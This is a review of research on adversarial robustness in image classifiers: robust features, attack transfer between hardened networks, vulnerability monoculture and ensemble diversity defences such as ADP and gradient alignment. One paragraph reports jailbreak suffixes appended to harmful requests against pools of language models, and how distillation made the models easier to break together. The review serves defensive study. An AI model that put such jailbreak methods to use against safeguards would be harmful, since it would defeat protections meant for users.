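The usual explanation for why hardened networks resemble each other is that they have fewer patterns in the data to choose from. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image datasets contain two kinds of pattern that help to predict the class. Some survive small perturbations, while others are highly predictive but easy for an attacker to reverse. Ordinary training uses both, but adversarial training penalises reliance on the fragile ones.

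A rough calculation shows why having fewer features available could make networks more alike. If two networks each picked 10 features at random from 100, they would share one on average. If they picked from only 20, they would share five. Real training favours the most predictive features, so trained networks probably share more in both cases.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. They scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label:

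$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho,\qquad \rho>0$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma,\qquad \gamma>0$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. Whether a feature is robust depends on the norm and the perturbation limit, so a larger limit leaves fewer robust features.

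To test whether hardened networks rely on robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to keep only the features that one such network uses. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they took another training image at random and altered it so that its representation in a hardened ResNet-50 closely matched that of the first image. They gave the altered image the first image's label. Features that the hardened network ignores should therefore come from the random starting image and have no connection with the label. They then trained a new network on these images without any attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an undefended ResNet-50.

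| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Inverted through undefended network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Inverted through hardened network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

The new network gained considerable robustness from the hardened network's images but almost none from the undefended network's. Other architectures produced the same pattern, so the images did not simply encode the first network's weights. Still, the new network recovered less than a third of the hardened network's accuracy at the larger limit. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this partly to robustness generalising poorly beyond the training images, and partly to differences between inverted and ordinary images.

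Their second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. They perturbed each image, within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, to make an undefended network place it in the next class on the list, and then labeled it with that class. To a person, every label in this training set looks wrong. A network trained on it still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. Robust features could not have helped, because the new labels paired each class's robust features with the next class. Non-robust features must therefore carry information about the classes.

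Ilyas and colleagues propose that these features also explain why attacks transfer between undefended networks. They trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result complicates the explanation for why hardened networks are alike. If undefended networks already share their non-robust features, removing those features would not obviously make networks more alike. The explanation works only if hardened networks overlap more in the features they use than undefended networks do.

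### Adversarial training as a prior

In one simple case, Ilyas and colleagues could calculate what adversarial training does to features. The two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma_*$. The best ordinary classifier takes the sign of $x^\top\Sigma_*^{-1}\mu$, which gives heavy weight to directions in which the data vary little. Adversarial training under a small enough ℓ2 limit learns the same mean but replaces the covariance with

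$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the perturbation limit. Take two directions, one with mean 1 and variance 1, and the other with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both separate the classes equally well, since each mean is one standard deviation from zero. But a perturbation of 0.1 is enough to cancel the second. The ordinary classifier gives the two directions weights of 1 and 10. With $1/\lambda=0.1$, the hardened classifier gives them weights of 0.84 and 0.73. It has not discarded the fragile direction, but it no longer depends on it so heavily.

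*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, by largely the same group, extends this view to deep networks. A prior here is a preference for certain features, which the trainer builds in by choosing which perturbations the network must resist. In one experiment, the researchers made limited changes to an image to bring its representation close to that of a different image. A small change was enough for an undefended ResNet-50, but the representation in a hardened one stayed far from the target until the change was much larger than the training limit. Inverting the hardened network's representations also produced recognisable images of classes absent from its training data. Hardening thus affects features well beyond the perturbations used in training, which fits the finding of Nanda and colleagues that hardened networks share invariances on images built from noise. However,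 a prior can narrow the choice of features without making every network learn the same ones.

### Doubts about the explanation, and other causes

Some adversarial examples do not seem to use features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. Ensembles should cope well with bugs, because a second member with different weights is unlikely to have the same bugs.

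Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary image features, and argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of robust features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On that view, robust and non-robust features are entangled, and hardening would change how a network uses a pattern more than which patterns it uses.

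Several other causes could make hardened networks similar, and researchers have tested some far more than others. The evidence is strongest for the training loss. Nanda and colleagues found that networks hardened with different losses shared far fewer invariances than networks hardened with the same loss. The choice of loss should have mattered much less if the similarity came only from the robust features in the data.

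Shared training data must matter too, but the networks need not train on identical images. Nanda and colleagues found that hardening also increased shared invariances between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although both datasets come from the same larger collection of photographs. Separately, a shortage of data could leave networks hardened on the same dataset with the same gaps. Ilyas and colleagues discuss a theoretical model by Schmidt and co-authors in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the input's dimension. The model concerns how well a single classifier can perform, so it does not test whether networks share gaps.

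Limited capacity may also explain why hardened models share features and failures. A network too small to learn every robust feature might keep only the most useful ones, which would be much the same for every network. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) cites a study by Wu and co-authors that found more transfer between models with similar architectures, lower capacity and high test accuracy. The evidence for hardened networks is less direct. Grefenstette and colleagues gained three points of robust accuracy by doubling a network's size, so capacity limits robustness, but they did not measure whether larger networks share fewer failures.

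Finally, some images are ambiguous. A blurred CIFAR-10 cat may already look somewhat like a dog, and a small perturbation could push it across the decision boundary of any accurate classifier. Two hardened networks would then both fail on such images even if their representations were unrelated. One could test this by comparing shared failures on clear and ambiguous images, using labels from several people to tell the two apart. Neither Ilyas and colleagues nor the main transfer studies divide their images this way.

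### From shared features to shared failures

Two networks can compute identical features and still fail on different perturbations. Suppose both compute the same two features, which each equal 1 on a clean image, and each network classifies the image correctly if its weighted sum of the features is positive. Network A uses the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and network B uses 0.1 and 0.9. An attacker can lower the two features by a total of 1.5. Lowering the first feature by 1.5 reduces A's output to −0.35 but leaves B's at 0.85, so only A misclassifies the image. Lowering the second by 1.5 makes only B misclassify it. No attack within the limit makes both networks fail, because their outputs add up to the sum of the features, which starts at 2 and cannot fall below 0.5. An ensemble that averages the two outputs therefore resists every attack within the limit, although each network is vulnerable on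 its own.

Ensemble members that rely on different features can still fail on the same image. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker can alter a cat's ears and its tail at full strength in the same image. If one member relies only on the ears and the other only on the tail, that image fools both whenever each could be fooled separately. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker would have to divide the perturbation budget between the ears and the tail.

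An ensemble's robustness depends on whether its members are vulnerable in the same directions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured this overlap by finding many independent directions in which an attack succeeds. For two fully connected networks on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, the perturbations that transferred from one to the other formed a 25-dimensional space. The two networks' decision boundaries also lay at similar distances from the images in adversarial directions, so a perturbation just large enough to cross one boundary had to be only slightly larger to cross the other. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), two models' boundaries were on average closer to each other than either was to the images, even for adversarially trained models.

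Two accurate but vulnerable models for the same task do not always share adversarial examples. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

### Attacks made with hardened models

If hardened networks use features that most other networks also use, attacks made with them should transfer well. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this with targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong class. Transferring a chosen class is better evidence of shared features than transferring an arbitrary mistake. They used an undefended ResNet-50 and several hardened on ImageNet under ℓ2 limits from 0.01 to 5 as source networks. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 images, each with a randomly assigned target class, using 300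 steps of an attack that combined momentum, random image transformations and gradient blurring.

The next table gives success rates against undefended targets for perturbations of up to 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. ViT is a transformer, and CLIP is a transformer-based model trained to match images with captions.

| Target | Undefended source | Source hardened at ℓ2 0.1 | Source hardened at ℓ2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
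| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks transferred best to convolutional targets when the source had been hardened with a perturbation limit of about 0.1, which is very small for ImageNet. Transformers were most vulnerable to attacks from somewhat more robust sources. Attacks from sources hardened beyond these levels transferred less well. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the non-robust features that undefended networks use, so attacks made with robust networks don't change those features.

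The pattern was different when the targets were also hardened. Springer and colleagues attacked five ImageNet networks with different architectures, all hardened at an ℓ2 limit of 3. Examples from the undefended source did not transfer to them, but attacks succeeded substantially more often as the source became more robust. The best source for attacking a hardened network is therefore another hardened network.

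Springer and colleagues also tested whether the attacks changed many features or just a few vulnerable ones. They perturbed 990 images to bring their representations in the source network closer to those of ten other images, then measured how similar the perturbed and target images' representations were in a different network. The average cosine similarity in Xception was 0.46 with an undefended source, 0.59 with one hardened at 0.1, and 0.40 with one hardened at 5. In ViT, the figures were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09. They conclude that undefended networks may share few features, and that attacks transfer between them through a small number of very vulnerable ones. These results provide some of the evidence needed to support the explanation from robust features, but every source was a ResNet-50, and the representation test did not use pairs of hardened networks.

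Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared hardened and undefended networks as both sources and targets. They hardened 36 ImageNet architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, with a fast form of adversarial training under an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. The transfer tests used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in a hardened and an undefended version. They made the adversarial examples from 2,000 images, under a limit of 16/255, using MIG, a momentum attack that averages gradients over progressively brighter copies of the image. The table gives the targets' average accuracy. The clean figures are averages of the accuracies the paper reports for each target.

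| Examples made on | Accuracy of hardened targets | Accuracy of undefended targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Undefended sources | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Hardened sources | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Awad and colleagues conclude that hardened networks are especially effective at attacking one another, but hardened sources lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount on hardened targets (51 percentage points) and undefended ones (52). Much of the gap in accuracy under these attacks, 13.16% for hardened targets and 26.58% for undefended ones, therefore comes from the hardened targets' lower clean accuracy. The source did make a large difference to hardened targets, which lost only 16 points to undefended sources.

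The perturbations were also eight times as large as those used in training. Even a direct 20-step PGD attack of 5/255 reduced the hardened targets to about 10% accuracy on average. The study shows that hardened networks fail together well outside their training limit, but not whether they do so within it. The CIFAR-10 transfer test of Mądry and colleagues used the training limit, and a hardened source was again much more damaging than an unhardened one, so its advantage is not limited to oversized perturbations.

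Results for individual pairs varied with architecture. Hardened convolutional networks averaged 9.0% accuracy against attacks from other hardened convolutional networks and 23.8% against attacks from the small transformer. The transformer averaged 19.3% against attacks from convolutional networks. Mixing architectures may therefore give a hardened ensemble some diversity, although accuracies this low leave little protection at 16/255.

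To explain the transfer, Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels most influenced a DenseNet-121. In an image of an ostrich, the hardened version responded to the head, body and legs, while the undefended version responded to feathers and patches of background. This fits the robust-features account, but it is only an illustration from one architecture.

### Failing on the same inputs

These transfer experiments measure whether an attack made with one network fools another. An ensemble's robustness also depends on whether any single perturbation fools enough of its members at once, which the experiments do not measure. Every example that fools both its source and its target is a shared failure, so successful transfer sets a lower limit on how common shared failures are. Failed transfer is much weaker evidence that shared failures are rare, because an attack aimed at both networks might still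 have succeeded.

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned transfer into a measure of similarity and applied it to 69 undefended ImageNet networks. They attack networks $A$ and $B$ separately to get $x_A$ and $x_B$, using only the set $X$ of images that both classify correctly, and then swap the results:

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\log\max\Big\{\epsilon_s,\ \frac{100}{2|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big(\mathbb 1[A(x_B)\ne y]+\mathbb 1[B(x_A)\ne y]\big)\Big\}$$

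The small constant $\epsilon_s$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Otherwise, the score is the logarithm of the average transfer rate in percent, so two identical networks score about 4.6 if the attack always succeeds. Hwang and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on 5,000 images. They chose networks with clean accuracies between 79% and 83% so that differences in quality would not distort the comparison.

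Among undefended networks, changing the architecture adds the most diversity and changing the random starting weights adds very little. The average score across the 69 architectures was 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%. ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their starting weights scored 4.23, or about 69%. Changing the learning rate and similar settings lowered this only to 4.05, while changing the training method, such as the form of data augmentation or the use of semi-supervised learning, lowered it to 3.27, or about 26%.

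Averaging two networks' logits tended to reduce error on clean images more when the networks were less similar, with a correlation of −0.32 between similarity score and error reduction across all 2,346 pairs. Hwang and colleagues also found that pairs with high similarity scores tended to make the same misclassifications under attack. They did not measure the robust accuracy of the ensembles.

Hwang and colleagues left hardened networks out of their main comparison because they have lower clean accuracy, but separately compared five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that were hardened with different forms of adversarial training. The average score was 3.15, or about 23%. They note that this is slightly below the score for ResNet-50 networks trained with different ordinary methods, and infer that the choice of adversarial training method matters about as much as the choice of ordinary method.

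That comparison probably makes the hardened networks look more diverse than they are, because even a direct attack on a hardened network often fails. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost about 43% of its correct answers to a direct seven-step attack. If the five ResNet-18 networks were similarly robust, a transfer rate of 23% would be more than half the success rate of a direct attack. For the undefended ResNet-50 networks, the transfer rate is about a quarter of the direct rate.

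Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure joint failure more directly, by counting how many different attacks are needed to break most of a group of models. For a pool of $M$ models and an input $x$, let $C(x')$ be the set of models that a perturbed version $x'$ fools. The systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) at coverage $c$ is

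$$\mathrm{SAR}_c=\frac1M\,\min_V\Big\{|V|:\ \Big|\bigcup_{x'\in V}C(x')\Big|\ge cM\Big\}$$

where $V$ is a set of allowed perturbed inputs. Suppose there are 20 models and the coverage is 0.85, so the attacker must break 17 of them. If one perturbation fools 12 models and a second fools five others, the SAR is at most 2/20, or 0.1. If every perturbation fools only one model, it is 0.85. A low value indicates what Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a vulnerability monoculture.

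Finding the smallest set exactly is impractical, so they attack all the models jointly, remove those that fail, and repeat the attack on the rest. The count $\hat k$ can only overestimate the true minimum $k^*$. If each joint attack breaks at least a share $\alpha$ of the models that the best possible attack would break, then

$$k^*\le\hat k\le\Big(1+\frac{\ln\tau}{\alpha}\Big)k^*,\qquad \tau=\lceil cM\rceil$$

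Even with a perfect joint attack, the estimate could be 3.8 times too high when there are 17 models to break. In practice $\alpha$ is unknown, so a weak attack can make a pool look more diverse than it is.

On MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues built three pools of 20 classifiers. The networks in the first pool differed only in their starting weights. Those in the second also differed in training data and regularisation, and those in the third also differed in architecture. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the third pool had clearly higher SAR than the others. They then trained 20 varied networks on labels from a single teacher network. The number of attacks needed to reach a coverage of 0.85 fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual networks barely changed, so measuring each network's robustness separately would not have revealed the effect.

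They found a similar effect in language models, using text appended to harmful requests as the attack. Breaking every model in a pool of six took 3.26 different attacks on average. After the models were fine-tuned on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, it took 3.07, and after further fine-tuning on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6, it took 1.73. For a more varied pool of eight, the averages were 5.41, 4.07 and 3.82. These declines may be partly due to individual models becoming easier to break. But in a separate pool of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% while SAR at 0.85 coverage fell by 15.0%, so shared weaknesses appear to have increased as well.

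For a majority-vote ensemble, the relevant coverage is just over half. If SAR at that coverage is $1/M$, a single input fools a majority of the members, and the vote fails unless their wrong answers differ. In the pool of six language models, breaking half took about 1.2 attacks on average, even before the fine-tuning.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not test pools of adversarially trained classifiers, and their measure, SAR, could be misleading for such pools. They set SAR to 1 when no set of attacks reaches the required coverage. A pool of 20 identical hardened networks with 50% robust accuracy would therefore score 1 on the half of the images where attacks fail and 0.05 on the rest. The average would be 0.525, which would suggest considerable diversity even though the networks are identical.

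## Diversity in the members' outputs

Separately trained members tend to fail on the same inputs, so some researchers train them as a group and add a term to the loss that rewards disagreement. Disagreement about the correct class would make the ensemble less accurate. Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP), which Pang, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), therefore rewards diversity only in the probabilities that members give to the wrong classes. An attacker fools a member by making it rate one of those classes most probable. Pang and colleagues reason that if the members favour different wrong classes, a perturbation that fools one is less likely to fool the rest.

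Earlier research on ensembles usually defined diversity by how much the members' errors differ. This definition suits weak classifiers, which make many errors. Deep networks classify nearly all their training images correctly, so training them to make different errors would mainly lower their accuracy.

### Entropy and volume

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members and there are $K$ classes. For each member, delete the true class from its probabilities and scale the remaining $K-1$ numbers so that they form a vector $\tilde p_m$ of ℓ2 length 1. ADP adds up the members' cross-entropy losses and subtracts

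$$\alpha\,\mathcal H(\bar p)+\beta\,\log\det G,\qquad G_{ij}=\tilde p_i^\top\tilde p_j$$

Here $\bar p$ is the mean prediction and $\mathcal H(\bar p)=-\sum_k\bar p_k\log\bar p_k$ is its entropy, which grows as the probability spreads more evenly over the classes. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two terms.

The determinant of $G$ is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the vectors $\tilde p_m$. For two members, the box is a parallelogram. If the angle between its sides is $\varphi$, its area is $\sin\varphi$, so the determinant is $1-\cos^2\varphi=\sin^2\varphi$.

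Take two members and four classes, with the first class correct, and let both members give it a probability of 0.7:

- **Parallel vectors.** Both members give the wrong classes (0.2, 0.1, 0). Scaling turns each vector into (0.89, 0.45, 0), and their dot product is 1. The determinant is $1\cdot1-1\cdot1=0$, and its logarithm is minus infinity.
- **Orthogonal vectors.** One member gives the wrong classes (0.3, 0, 0) and the other gives them (0, 0.15, 0.15). The scaled vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71), and their dot product is 0. The determinant is 1, the largest possible value, and its logarithm is 0.

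An intermediate pair, (0.2, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.2, 0), has a dot product of 0.8 and a determinant of 0.36 once normalized. Since probabilities cannot be negative, two members are orthogonal only if they put their wrong-class probability on entirely different classes. An ensemble with more members than wrong classes always has a determinant of zero.

The determinant has no useful effect without the entropy term, because it depends on the directions of the wrong-class vectors and not on how much probability they hold. Pang and colleagues prove that with $\alpha=0$ the loss is lowest when every member gives the true class a probability of 1, just as in ordinary training. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes. By itself it acts much like label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network towards a probability slightly below 1 for the true class. At the optimum, all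 members give the true class the same probability $\bar p_y$, which satisfies

$$\frac1{\bar p_y}=\frac{\alpha}{M}\log\frac{\bar p_y\,(K-1)}{1-\bar p_y}$$

For three members, ten classes and $\alpha=2$, the setting of the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the solution gives the true class a probability of about 0.59. If the number of members divides the number of wrong classes evenly, the determinant term gives each member an equal share of those classes. Each of the three members would therefore spread its remaining 0.41 over three wrong classes of its own, at about 0.14 each. The division of classes can differ from one image to the next, which is why Pang and colleagues call the method adaptive.

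They also considered the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a more familiar measure of disagreement, which is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' predictions. They rejected it because it includes the true class, so a large divergence can outweigh the cross-entropy loss and lead members to wrong answers.

### The original results

Pang and colleagues trained ensembles of three small residual networks (ResNet-20) and attacked them under ℓ∞ limits of 0.01 and 0.02, roughly one third and two thirds of the usual 8/255. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD started from the original image instead of a random point nearby.

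| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.22% | 93.26% | 93.44% |
| FGSM, 0.02 | 36.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| BIM, 0.01 | 18.5% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| BIM, 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.2% | 31.0% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| PGD, 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |

ADP appeared to double accuracy under PGD at the smaller limit without lowering clean accuracy. The individual members had clean error rates of 9.3% to 9.9% instead of 8.3% to 8.7%, but averaging their outputs more than made up for the difference.

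The entropy term accounts for about 20 of the 25 points gained under PGD at 0.01, and the determinant adds the other five. Pang and colleagues found that the entropy term also increased the measured diversity, since it constrains only the mean prediction and leaves the members free to divide the wrong-class probability differently. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain came from diversity and how much from smoother outputs.

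On CIFAR-100, ADP raised accuracy under PGD at 0.01 only from 11.7% to 18.3%. Pang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to numerical difficulties, because each of the 99 wrong classes receives very little probability.

They also combined ADP with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Half of each batch consisted of PGD examples with perturbation limits drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.05. At a limit of 0.02, adding ADP to this training raised accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2% under PGD and from 27.8% to 34.0% under BIM.

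### The 2020 re-test

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen published defences, including ADP. They saw nothing in ADP's loss that should mask gradients, so they expected standard attacks to work. Two oddities in the original results made them suspect that the attacks had stopped too early.

One odd result was that an ensemble with no adversarial training seemed more robust than a hardened one. Under BIM at 0.02, the ensemble trained with ADP alone had 31.0% accuracy and the hardened ensemble had 27.8%. Tramèr and colleagues give the 31.0% figure as 30.4%, which is the result for PGD. Under PGD, the hardened ensemble was slightly ahead. The other odd result was that BIM tended to do more damage than PGD, although the two attacks differ only in where they start.

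The original attacks took ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, which total exactly $\varepsilon$. An attack that starts from the original image can therefore bring a pixel to its limit only if the gradient keeps the same sign at all ten steps. PGD starts from a random point, which may put a pixel near $-\varepsilon$ when the most damaging value is $+\varepsilon$, and ten steps cover only about half of that distance. This could explain why PGD did less damage than BIM.

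Tramèr and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 ensemble that Pang and colleagues had released, keeping the perturbation limit at 0.01. They first strengthened PGD and then added the Brendel & Bethge (B&B) attack. B&B starts from a heavily perturbed image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary toward the original image.

| Attack at a limit of 0.01 | Accuracy of the ADP ensemble |
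|---|---|
| PGD as in the original paper | 48% |
| PGD with steps three times as large | 26% |
| PGD with 50 steps | 20% |
| PGD with 250 steps | 10% |
| PGD with 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| B&B added | 5% |
| B&B repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Tripling the step size removed 22 of the 48 points without extra gradient computations. Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, which suggests that it had converged by then.

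In *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2020) object that the B&B attack started from perturbations of 0.15, far more than ADP could be expected to withstand. But those perturbations were only starting points, and the re-test measured accuracy at a perturbation of 0.01. PGD had also reduced accuracy to 7% before B&B was used.

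ADP makes PGD's search harder. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran 50 steps of PGD from five random starts, with perturbations limited to 0.01. A three-member ADP ensemble kept 9.3% accuracy, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary ensemble. At a limit of 0.02, the ADP ensemble kept 0.4% and the ordinary ensemble kept none.

Some of that difference is probably due to gradient masking. Yang and colleagues found that an eight-member ADP ensemble had 4.9% accuracy under white-box attack at 0.02 but only 0.4% under attacks transferred from ordinary ensembles. Athalye and colleagues list it as a warning sign of masking when transferred attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. How an ensemble combines its members' outputs also seems to matter. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) measured 5.98% accuracy under PGD when a three-member ensemble averaged its probabilities and 0.87% when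 it averaged its logits. Their own attack, designed for ensembles, reduced the accuracy with averaged probabilities to 0.34%.

Keeping the parameters secret does not restore much protection. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) gave the attacker training images and let it train a substitute model on the defence's outputs for those images. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, ADP was less than 25 percentage points more accurate than an undefended network under every attack they tried.

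### Different wrong answers, same weakness

ADP controls the members' outputs on clean training images but does not directly constrain how those outputs change when an attacker perturbs the image. Two members can have orthogonal wrong-class vectors while relying on the same fragile feature to recognise the true class.

The orthogonal pair from the earlier example shows how this can happen. On the clean image, the members output (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.15, 0.15). Suppose a perturbation removes the feature that both use to recognise the first class, and the probability of that class falls to 0.1 in each. If the wrong classes keep their proportions, the outputs become (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.45, 0.45). Both members are now wrong, and their mean, (0.1, 0.45, 0.225, 0.225), gives the second class the highest probability. The determinant is 1 both before and after the attack.

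Splitting the wrong-class probability helps a little here if the proportions stay fixed, because the attacker has to push the true class's probability below 0.33 to fool the orthogonal pair, compared with 0.4 for the parallel pair. But the proportions can change under attack, since ADP trains them on clean images only. An attacker with access to both members can look for a perturbation that raises the same wrong class in each.

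Researchers have measured different levels of attack transfer between ADP's members. Pang and colleagues reported that ADP made transfer much harder, whereas Yang and colleagues found that 60% to 70% of attacks still transferred. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) is closer to the first result. It describes an ensemble of three ADP networks whose members often resisted attacks made on one another, although none was robust to an attack on itself. Even where transfer is low, an attacker can target all the members together, as in the re-test.

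### ADP as an addition to adversarial training

The 2020 re-test covered ADP without adversarial training, so it does not settle whether ADP helps an ensemble that is already hardened. The original evidence that ADP helps such an ensemble came from the same ten-step attacks as the other original results and is no more reliable than they are.

Bui and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They used joint adversarial training with and without ADP, keeping the architecture and number of ensemble members the same. The next table gives robust accuracy under PGD with 100 or 250 steps and under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100. "CNN" is a plain convolutional network.

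| Ensemble | PGD, without ADP | PGD, with ADP | AutoAttack, without ADP | AutoAttack, with ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two ResNets | 42.8% | 44.2% | 18.5% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-10, three ResNets | 43.8% | 45.1% | 18.4% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, two CNNs | 39.7% | 42.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, three CNNs | 40.8% | 43.9% | 25.5% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-100, two CNNs | 29.7% | 30.9% | 15.1% | 14.8% |
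| CIFAR-100, three CNNs | 32.8% | 36.2% | 15.8% | 23.0% |

Under PGD, ADP was ahead in all six cases. Under AutoAttack, it was slightly behind in all but the two ensembles of three CNNs, by margins too small to mean much on the 1,000 test images used. The seven-point gain for the three-CNN ensemble on CIFAR-100 is the best evidence in ADP's favour, but that ensemble was also 12 points more accurate on clean images than the one without ADP, so the gain may reflect better training in general rather than more diversity under attack.

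The baselines are also weak. The hardened ResNet ensembles were about 25 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, whereas AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' hardened network by only three points. A regulariser that improves such weak ensembles might not improve well-hardened ones.

*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) reports higher figures for ensembles of eight ResNet-20 networks at 8/255. ADP had 35.53% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Further training on attacks against the whole ensemble, with an extra penalty for confident mistakes, raised this to 40.36%, the best result in the comparison. On CIFAR-100, the same further training raised accuracy only from 17.37% to 17.88%. The paper suggests that ADP makes each member good at some classes and poor at others, which works less well when there are many classes.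 The comparison does not include an ensemble hardened without a diversity term, so ADP's contribution is unknown.

ADP at least adds relatively little training time. Pang and colleagues measured about 10% more than for an ordinary ensemble. Yang and colleagues found that training three networks took two hours with ADP, one hour without it, and 11.5 hours with adversarial training. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) tests the regulariser outside security, as a way to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For that purpose, the members' outputs themselves matter, and the members do not need to have different weaknesses.

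## Diversity in the members' input gradients

ADP does not control how the members' outputs change when an attacker alters the image. For small perturbations, that change depends on the gradient of each member's loss with respect to the image. If two members' gradients point the same way, a perturbation that raises one loss also raises the other. If the gradients are perpendicular, a small step along one leaves the other member's loss nearly unchanged. Several training methods therefore add a loss term that pushes the members' gradients apart.

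### Gradient Alignment Loss

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, wanted to shrink the set of directions in which an attack fools several members at once. Measuring that set directly is too slow to do at every training step, so they use the alignment of the gradients as a stand-in. Write $g_a$ for the gradient of member $a$'s loss. The cosine similarity of two gradients is

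$$\cos(g_a,g_b)=\frac{g_a^\top g_b}{\|g_a\|_2\,\|g_b\|_2}$$

They would like to lower the largest cosine among all pairs of members, but a maximum is awkward for gradient descent because it depends on only one pair at a time. The Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL) replaces it with a smooth approximation:

$$\mathrm{GAL}=\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(g_a,g_b)\big)$$

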